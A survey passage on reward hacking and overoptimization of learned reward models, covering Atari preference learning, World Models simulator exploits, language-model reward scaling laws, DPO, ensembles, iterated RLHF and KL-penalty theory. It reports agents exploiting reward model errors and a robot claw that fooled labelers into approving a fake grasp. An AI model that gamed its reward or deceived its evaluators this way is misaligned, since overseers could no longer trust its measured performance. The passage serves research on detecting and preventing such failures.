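In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test on nine games. The agent first learned to imitate an expert's recorded games, then trained for 50 million steps on a learned reward. The researchers updated the reward model every 100,000 steps. The largest runs used 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them collected before training on the learned reward began, and other runs used as few as 1,133.

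The table compares agents trained on synthetic labels with agents trained on the true reward. The last column shows the results of freezing a finished reward model and training a new agent on it.

| Game | Score with an updated reward model | Score with the true reward | Much worse with a frozen reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | No |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | No |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | No |
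| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | Yes |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | Yes |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | No |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | Yes |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | No |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | No |

The true reward gave higher scores in seven of the nine games, but agents did not necessarily hack the learned reward in all seven. The comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's play, while the true reward covered all of it. Comparisons also don't record the size of a difference, so a clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 get the same label when compared with one worth 10.

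In Seaquest, where the gap was largest, the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air. Ibarz and colleagues say this was mainly because they hid the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty. An agent that stayed underwater could make up for the penalty by using the extra time to shoot enemies.

For the frozen test, the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained new agents with it. The new agents never did significantly better than the originals, even though the reward model had already learned from the full set of comparisons, which should have made their task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and the reward model's score kept rising while the game score collapsed.

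Ibarz and colleagues attribute such exploits partly to reward models that give reward at the wrong time. Their reward models matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. Suppose picking up a key is worth 100 points, but the reward model instead gives 10 points for each of the ten steps before the pickup. An agent that walks to the key and takes it earns 100 points under both the game score and the reward model, so the reward model looks accurate. But an agent that stops one step short can earn 10 points per step from the reward model for as long as it stands there.

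When the researchers kept updating the reward model, labelers could mark down exploits once these became common, much as lost games correct a value network. Exploits still sometimes started. Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score temporarily fall while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong.

Correction also depends on the exploit appearing in the clips. The labeling schedule implies about 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps at first and about five, or ten clips, by the end. If an exploit takes up 20% of the agent's play, ten random clips have an 89% chance of showing it at least once. If it takes up 1%, the chance is about 10%.

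The evidence is limited because Ibarz and colleagues ran each synthetic experiment three times, and their plots of the three failures show one run per game. Neither they nor Christiano and colleagues used a KL anchor, so the experiments also do not show how much one would have helped.

### Why a reward model can fail with a new agent

In the frozen test, the reward model stopped receiving corrections and was used to train a different agent from the one it had learned alongside. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the second change in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model together with one agent, froze the reward model, and used it to train new agents from random weights.

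In HalfCheetah, a task where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, the researchers varied how much the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training made the first agent better but the new agents worse. The researchers suspect the new agents did worse because nearly all the clips then showed good running, so the reward model learned little about how to get from bad running to good. The Pong agents may have failed for the opposite reason, because all their clips came from early play.

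In a simpler task, agents earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. The first agent, which trained with the reward model, rarely left that room, so few clips showed the other one. A single reward network gave high scores to some places in the unfamiliar room, an error similar to one OpenAI had warned about in 2016. Some new agents went to those places and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first.

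Averaging helps because the networks make different mistakes in places they have not learned about. If their errors were independent, averaging five networks would divide the typical error by about 2.2. Averaging hardly changed the first agent's performance, so a study that tests only the first agent would miss this benefit. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network, which may have made their frozen reward models easier to exploit.

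An unfamiliar agent probably doesn't explain all of Ibarz and colleagues' result, though. They say that scores dropped when the new agents learned to exploit loopholes. If the only problem had been that beginners were guided poorly, scores would probably have been low from the start.

Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons may not reveal these problems. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The reward model was 96.6% accurate at ranking reaching the target above just folding the arm. But the trained agent folded its arm and then spun, and the reward model scored this much higher than reaching the target.

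### When labelers reward the wrong behavior

Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents on labels from contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Human labels gave better results than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

The contractors were supposed to judge only what happened in each clip, but they also preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating behavior that achieved nothing. For example, if labelers prefer clips where a character walks toward a ladder, the agent may learn to walk back and forth instead of climbing, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle rode in circles.

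In Montezuma's Revenge, labelers marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalize death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. Labelers also made simple mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, but these mattered less and did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge.

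Labelers can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Dharna and colleagues point out that the labelers could see the scene from only one angle. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge.

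Updating the reward model would not by itself have stopped the claw's trick, because labelers watching from the same angle would have kept approving it. The reward model had correctly learned their mistaken judgments. This is the first of Karpathy's two faults, while the frozen Atari reward models mostly show the second.

The Pong result complicates Ibarz and colleagues' main conclusion, that continued human feedback prevents reward hacking in Atari games. They base this conclusion on their report that reward hacking persisted only when they froze the feedback. Their synthetic experiments, in which every new label reflected the game score, fit this conclusion. But in Pong, the agent kept receiving new human labels and still gained reward by dropping the ball. If the designers wanted it to win, that is reward hacking too. However, the results with human labels are weaker evidence because they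 come from a single run for each game and number of labels.

### An agent that exploited a learned simulator

A learned environment can fail in the same way as a learned reward. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a version of the shooting game Doom. The agent earned one point for each step it survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network to predict what would happen next, including whether the agent would die. The agent then trained entirely inside these predictions, without playing the real game.

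In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball started to form, the agent could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in Doom. The reward formula was correct, but the network that determined whether the agent was still alive made the game too easy.

Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by raising the simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. The table shows how many steps agents survived on average in the simulator and then in 100 games of real Doom.

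| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Agents with nearly perfect scores in the simulator survived no longer in the real Doom game than an agent that moves at random, which lasts about 210 steps, so they had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, so the agents needed no trick to survive. At higher temperatures, an agent could not rely on a particular error happening every time. The researchers needed the real game to find out that a temperature of 1.15 worked best, because the setting with the highest simulator scores did worst in the real game.

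Both kinds of network learn from a limited set of examples, and training then favors whatever behavior they overrate. Suppose an agent can choose from ten plans that are all worth 0, and a network's estimates of their value have random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average, or about 3.2 with 1,000 plans. The effect on the agent's choice is the same whether the network overrated a plan directly or wrongly predicted that the plan would keep the agent alive.

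For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a similar remedy, in which the agent plays the real game, the new recordings are added to the simulator's training data, and the process repeats. MuZero updated its learned model in this way throughout training. *RENEW* (2026) instead uses preferences to repair learned simulators of mazes, sliding puzzles and the box-pushing game Sokoban. When labels were limited to 10,000, frequent updates helped the simulator more than getting extra information from each round of comparisons.

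### Newer tests of frozen and updated rewards

Recent studies have tested parts of the question, but none of those described here reran the Atari comparison. *OPRIDE* (2026) had fifteen people each make 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games, and its method did better than the alternatives in all five. The method was designed to limit overoptimization, which its developers say noisy labels make worse. But it learned from recorded play, so the study did not test whether labelers can correct an agent's new exploits as they appear.

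Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started with a flawed, human-written reward. They trained an agent on it, collected preferences between the agent's behavior and that of a reference policy, and used those preferences to learn a correction to the reward. They then retrained the agent on the corrected reward and repeated the process. When the human-written reward ranked two attempts wrongly, the method tended to lower the reward for the worse attempt rather than raise it for the better one.

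On simulated tasks that earlier researchers had chosen for studying reward hacking, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The result supports OpenAI's guess that a little feedback could have fixed the problem in CoastRunners, although the labels were synthetic and the researchers did not test that game.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) found a case where freezing the reward model helped. They used four small grid games and three simulated robots, most of which had a loophole in the reward itself. For example, a robot arm could earn 50 extra points by holding its tip in a certain place. They trained a reward model on the rewards from play that did not use the loophole, froze it, and trained the agent on its predictions.

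In five of the seven tasks, this agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. If the reward model had kept learning from the observed rewards, which were flawed, it would have learned to reward the loophole too. Updates did remove errors in the Atari experiments, where the new labels came from a program with access to the true score.

Freezing failed in the other two tasks. In one, the shortest route crossed a forbidden square, and a supervisor punished the agent for taking that route. The supervisor was always present in the reward model's training data but absent half the time in the full game, where the agent performed far worse than one trained on the true reward. In the other, a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato, and the agent watered fewer tomatoes while its observed reward rose.

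Opryshko and colleagues found that in one of ten runs with a four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model. The model predicted far more reward than any policy could truly earn, while the robot's real performance collapsed. The average over all ten runs barely changed, so the task looked safe unless the runs were examined separately.

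## Controlled experiments on overoptimization of language-model reward models

In the game experiments, researchers could check a learned reward against a hidden score. Writing has no such score, so researchers need a separate judge to tell whether a language model's answers are getting better or worse. The earliest experiments used human judges.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, letting some move much further from the starting model than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually people tended to like summaries less when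 the reward model scored them higher.

The researchers published summaries from a policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting point. Janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, notes that nearly all of them follow one template, including misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise". The summaries still conveyed what most posts were about. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a more complete collapse a year earlier, when a policy trained without a KL penalty earned high scores from a sentiment model by writing gibberish.

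Stiennon and colleagues also optimized summaries for ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than with their reward models, which were trained on people's choices. ROUGE involves no learned network, so this is evidence against the claim that rewards degrade because they are learned.

Another early case is a well-known anecdote. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on human preferences in Atari games, told Janus that his team at OpenAI had accidentally overoptimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model steered every story it received toward a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

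Dharna and colleagues suggest that labelers had consistently rated wedding stories as very positive. Christiano attributes more of the behavior to the network. A weak predictor of sentiment probably predicts with much more confidence for weddings than for other happy events, so a wedding gets the highest score however the story began. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a high score means that people would almost certainly choose the text, so an obviously happy scene can outscore a happier one that the network has trouble recognizing. Nobody published measurements that could decide between these explanations, and the team tried only prompts from fiction.

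### Replacing the judges with a larger model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. A policy wrote pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the gold model scored both and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers kept 10% for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

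After optimizing a policy against each proxy, the researchers shifted the proxy and gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 on both, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model and involves no training. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This changes the distribution of answers, as training would, and the new distribution's KL divergence from the original policy has an exact formula.

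To derive it, give each answer a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score. A single answer is equally likely to have any percentile. The best of n answers has percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by that amount. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the best of n answers, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

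$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats.

Gao and colleagues measured distance as the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For best-of-n, they found that the gold score closely follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The αd part is the initial improvement, and the βd² part is a loss that grows faster than the improvement. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The table shows the curve for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

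| Answers per prompt (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, the peak comes at about 150 answers per prompt, but losing the whole improvement would take about 24 million. Best-of-n is therefore a fairly safe way to use a flawed reward model, if only because overdoing it takes so much computation.

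The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. It then predicted the results of a new experiment, with n up to 60,000, well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

For reinforcement learning, where training changes the policy itself, they found a different curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

This function peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. If α is three times β, for example, the peak is at d = e², or about 7.4, which is a KL divergence of about 55 nats. The score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers acknowledge that the formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

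Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same score, and also far more before further optimization lowered it. Best-of-n only picks among answers sampled from the original policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one and can change the policy in ways unrelated to reward. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows quite different amounts of optimization in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

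### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same for proxies of every size, while β shrank steadily as proxy size increased. Early progress was therefore similar with small and large proxies, but the large ones remained useful for longer.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Beyond that, each increase in data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. The benefit came from new information rather than longer training, since training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

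Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected when they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy wrote better answers before optimization and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy should have had a bigger gap if stronger agents always found more exploits, as the NetHack case suggests they might.

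Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and both models were weak by today's standards. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they did not think their own models could do.

### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in a reward model can explain why the gold score rises less than the proxy score, but they don't easily explain why it would fall. Suppose each proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected gold score of 1, because on average half of its proxy score is noise. An answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2, so further optimization still raises the expected gold score, but only half as much as the proxy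 score.

Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed gold scores with normal noise, and approximately for noise that stays within narrow limits. Their gold scores did fall, so the proxies' errors must have been of another kind. They think the main cause was that optimization led to answers unlike those in the training data, for which proxy and gold scores were less closely related. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. In other experiments, the researchers had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

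Stiennon and colleagues found direct evidence of a length bias in their reward models. They asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the exact formula for the best policy under the usual RLHF objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives

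$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until its own probabilities predict which answers people chose. The policy never earns a score from another network, so one might expect it to have nothing to exploit.

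Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that output quality can deteriorate even when the training method uses no separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and they used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data.

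The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the results are not evidence for either of these two curves over the other.

Policy size mattered more here than in Gao's experiments. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. A likely reason is that in these methods the policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a better reward model.

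Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain two comparisons, one favoring A over B and the other favoring B over A. Under DPO, a policy that writes A half the time and B half the time achieves the best possible fit to these data. So does a policy that writes A 1% of the time, B 1% of the time and C 98% of the time, because the comparisons constrain only the ratio between A and B. Real prompts have an enormous number of possible answers that, like C, nobody has compared. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that were absent from the data.

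This makes it harder to attribute overoptimization to the use of a separate reward model. With or without one, a limited set of comparisons has to determine how a policy treats a practically unlimited set of answers.

### How much safety more comparisons can buy

Gao's experiments showed that more comparisons help but gave no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the improvement in gold score grows roughly in proportion to

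$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The smaller of K and log M limits the improvement. A developer with plenty of data and a small budget gains by letting the policy move further. Once K exceeds log M, further movement brings no improvement, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify which of the remaining answers are better. This result comes from a simplified model in which each answer's quality is drawn at random from a normal distribution.

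To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached. The table shows how well four formulas fitted the results for the smallest proxy. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Assumed growth of the peak gold score | R² |
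|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The proposed formula had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for all three proxies when the gold model's labels were free of noise. With noisy labels, which the researchers tested on the two smaller proxies, the R² was 0.95 to 0.96. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish less clearly between √log M and log M. These two fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, while √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger ones with noise-free labels.

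If the formula is right, collecting more comparisons is an inefficient way to make optimization safer. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41% (a factor of √2). Doubling the improvement would take a trillion comparisons. The distance a policy can usefully move also grows slowly. Ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing from about ten times as many answers.

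Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar pattern with human labels. Each doubling of their data, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

The formula describes the best result that a given amount of data allows. It does not predict how badly a policy performs when it is optimized too far, since min(log M, K) levels off where Gao's curves turn down. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training policies, and reinforcement learning may use its KL budget much less efficiently.

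The theory also assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. A developer who observes which answers the policy learns to give, and then asks people to compare those, might get more information from each comparison.

### Collecting new comparisons between rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested updating the reward model as the policy changes. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. The trained models were small, with 410 million parameters for the policy and 70 million for most of the reward models.

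In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, and ended up below the starting model's score. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances. Reward models trained on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, particularly between 50 and 200 nats.

Those reward models had four times as much data by the last round, which could explain part of their advantage. But the researchers also trained reward models on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, and these prevented the collapse too. So which answers people compare matters, as well as how many. This agrees with the Atari experiments, where updated reward models worked better than frozen ones.

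The starting point for each new policy mattered just as much. The most reliable approach was to return to the original model every round and train it against the improved reward model. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then its outputs varied so little that even a better reward model could not easily correct it.

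Gao and colleagues had predicted the benefit of repeated rounds from their reinforcement learning curve. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the gold score should be βd ln k higher than after a single round. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the improvement. By this formula, each extra round adds less than the one before, and Wolf and colleagues found that progress slowed after three rounds. But they did not test the formula itself, because their policies trained for the full length in every round. Gao and colleagues had assumed that each round stops early and the next one continues from there.

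Some overoptimization remained after four rounds whichever design they used.

### Combining several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models on the same comparisons and look for disagreement. Suppose five reward models all give a sensible answer a score of 1, but give a strange answer scores of 6, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.2, so a policy trained on the average will learn to write it. If the policy is trained on the lowest of the five scores instead, the sensible answer scores higher, 1 to 0. A third option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement, such as half the variance, from the average, which leaves the sensible answer at 1 and lowers the strange answer to about −1.7.

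*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining scores from several reward models: averaging them, taking the lowest, and penalizing disagreement. The five reward models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. With best-of-n sampling, all three methods improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people, the improvement was up to about 75%. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented overoptimization entirely for n up to 12,500, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy.

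In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. This is consistent with reinforcement learning moving the policy further from its starting point, which gives it more chances to find answers that all five models overrate. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons will probably share some mistakes, which no way of combining their scores can reveal.

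Running five large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute by using a single network with three output layers that each produce a score. In reinforcement learning, this network reached about the same gold score as three complete reward models.

Wolf and colleagues found smaller benefits when they combined the reward models from successive rounds. With their smallest reward models, averaging the scores did no better than using the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did nearly as well as pooling all the data. Still, new comparisons were a more reliable remedy in that study.

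### Gold models and human judgment

A gold model is also a learned network and may share errors with the proxies. In Gao's experiments, they were all versions of GPT-3. If both the gold model and a proxy overrate confident-sounding mistakes, for example, a policy can learn to make them while its gold score keeps rising, which would make overoptimization look milder than it is. Gao and colleagues mention such correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real RLHF.

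The gold model could also make the opposite error and give low scores to answers people would like, because a heavily optimized policy writes answers unlike anything the gold model learned from. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model as Wolf and colleagues, so a quirk in that model could have affected both sets of results.

A gold model also leaves out human errors of judgment, such as those that led people to reward the simulated claw. In a gold-model experiment, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition, so studying a policy that learned to fool people would require a different method.

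Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with human judges, and Rafailov and colleagues saw it with GPT-4, so it is not an artifact of gold models. The exact numbers are less certain because nobody in these studies fitted Gao's curves or the √log M formula to human judgments. The distance at which real users would start to notice a decline could be quite different. Finding out would be expensive, since the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for training alone took thousands of hours of labelers' time.

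## Theory of the KL anchor

In the language-model experiments, quality rose and then fell as policies moved away from their starting point. A few short proofs show when this should happen and how much a KL anchor can help. Most start from the RLHF objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, because that objective has an exact solution.

### The best policy under the anchor

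Suppose that, for one prompt, the reference policy gives answer y the probability π_ref(y) and the reward model gives it the score r(y). The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its score, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that nothing does better, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, much as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) does. For any policy π, this gives

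$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

β ln Z is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the right-hand side is largest when π is π*.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the factor e^{r/β} is the evidence, and π* is the updated belief. For example, suppose the reference writes answers A and B equally often, and e^r is the probability that an answer is inoffensive, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With β = 1, π* writes A 80% of the time, which is the probability that an answer from the reference is A given that it is inoffensive.

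The strength of the anchor, β, determines how much weight the evidence gets. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1 means that people choose A over B with odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by e. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, as if it had counted the same evidence ten times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the weak-anchor case as treating the observation as absolute truth. Even a policy that updates perfectly on the evidence can be wrong, because the reward model can make mistakes.

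Without an anchor, the best policy gives all its probability to the top-scoring answer, or splits it among answers tied for the top. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A Go program can always play the best move without losing anything, but a chatbot is less useful if it answers every request for a poem with the same poem. The anchor is therefore useful partly because it preserves variety, which matters even when the reward has no errors.

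Korbak and colleagues go further and credit RLHF's success to the divergence penalty more than to reward maximization. They argue that maximizing reward alone ruins a model's text, while methods other than reinforcement learning that minimize a divergence work well. The argument is good on fluency and variety but weaker on exploitation, which depends on what the reward model gets wrong.

### A worked example

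Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is useless, B is good, and C is terrible but gets a high score from the reward model. Their reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 5, while their true rewards, meaning how people would rate the answers, are 0, 1 and −5. The table shows the best policy for several strengths of the anchor.

| Anchor | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Proxy reward | True reward | KL in nats |
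|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.375 | 0.616 | 0.009 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| β = 1 | 0.249 | 0.677 | 0.074 | 1.05 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.141 | 0.840 | 4.34 | −4.06 | 5.42 |
| No anchor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.00 | −5.00 | 6.91 |

With β = 2, the policy gains more true reward from writing B more often than it loses from writing C. As β falls, C's multiplier, e^{5/β}, grows from about 12 at β = 2 to 148 at β = 1 and 22,026 at β = 0.5, and it eventually outweighs C's tiny starting probability. True reward peaks at a β of about 1.96. A developer who saw only the proxy column could not find that peak, because the proxy reward keeps rising as β falls.

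A general rule explains the turn. Let s = 1/β, so that a larger s means a weaker anchor. Differentiating the formula for π* shows that each answer's probability changes at the rate π*(y)(r(y) − E[r]), so answers that score above the current average gain probability. If v is the true reward, its average therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[v]}{ds} = \mathbb{E}\big[v\,(r - \mathbb{E}[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}(v, r)$$

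where both the average and the covariance are taken over the current policy's answers. If the proxy is the true reward, then v = r and the covariance is a variance, which is never negative. Weakening the anchor then never lowers true reward. If C really were worth 5, the proxy column would be the true one.

When the learned and true rewards differ, true reward falls as soon as the two become negatively correlated among the answers the policy currently writes. In the example, their correlation under the reference policy is 0.82, high enough to satisfy most developers. But that correlation is a poor guide to the policy at β = 0.5, which mostly writes an answer that the reference policy almost never writes.

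*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows that the best policy's gain in proxy reward is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. In the example at β = 1, the gain is 0.35 + 0.19 = 0.54, which matches the difference between 0.50 and 1.05 apart from rounding. The paper also shows that the reward model's errors enter the true result through the factor e^{error/β}. C's error is 10, so this factor is 148 at β = 2 and about 485 million at β = 0.5.

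Fitting the comparison data better may not remove such errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model learns which answer people prefer but not by how much, so the error can grow without limit even when the training loss is as low as possible. They prove that averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the result and the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, but only if the models' errors average to zero.

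The formula also describes a policy that training may never reach. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared algorithms on a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to the highest proxy reward possible at each KL. PPO and GRPO, a related reinforcement learning algorithm, achieved only a fraction of the possible gain.

### How much a KL budget can change the reward

Suppose a policy π has moved K nats from the reference. Since KL(π‖π*) is never negative, the equation used to prove the formula implies that, for any positive β,

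$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \le \beta K + \beta \ln Z$$

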